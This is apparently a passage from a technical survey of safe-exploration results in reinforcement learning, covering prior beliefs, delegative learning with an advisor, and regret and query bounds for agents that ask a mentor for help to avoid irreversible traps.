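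The agent needs a prior belief about how the environment works, and the safety guarantee is only as reliable as that belief. In G, an agent that planned to choose "try" immediately would need to assign a probability of about 0.95 or more to B having an exit. The belief must usually link different states, so that the agent can learn about an action before trying it. Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute and still guarantees the chosen level of safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees with less computation for deterministic environments, provided the agent starts with some states it knows to be safe.

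The agent in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) can ask for help by letting an advisor choose an action and then observing the result. It starts with a finite list of candidate environments, each paired with a description of how the advisor would behave there. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best attainable long-run return, and must have at least some small probability of taking an optimal one. If the agent is in G at p = 0 and doesn't know which of two actions leads to the trap, one question is enough, because the advisor must choose the safe action. For a discount factor γ, the total discounted regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of questions is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, the regret is about 1,000 out of a possible 10,000 and the agent asks about ten questions, apart from constants that grow with the number of candidates.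 The agent can become much better than its advisor, who might choose among the safe actions almost at random.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without a list of candidate environments by assuming that a mentor's advice in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations, and that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. They prove that even under these assumptions, an agent that gradually stops asking for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach 0 as the planned run gets longer.

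*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high total payoff. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path. The proof divides the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states. If the mentor stays in G at p = 0 while the agent falls into B, the entire regret of n − 1 comes from being in a worse state. Measures computed along the agent's own path omit this loss.

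When d numbers describe each state, the regret and the number of questions over n steps are both of order n^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithms. For a million steps, this is about 32,000 when d = 1 but more than 500,000 when d = 10, so an agent in a complicated environment might ask for help on half of its steps. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would choose "try" in G, the agent may do the same and still satisfy the theorem.
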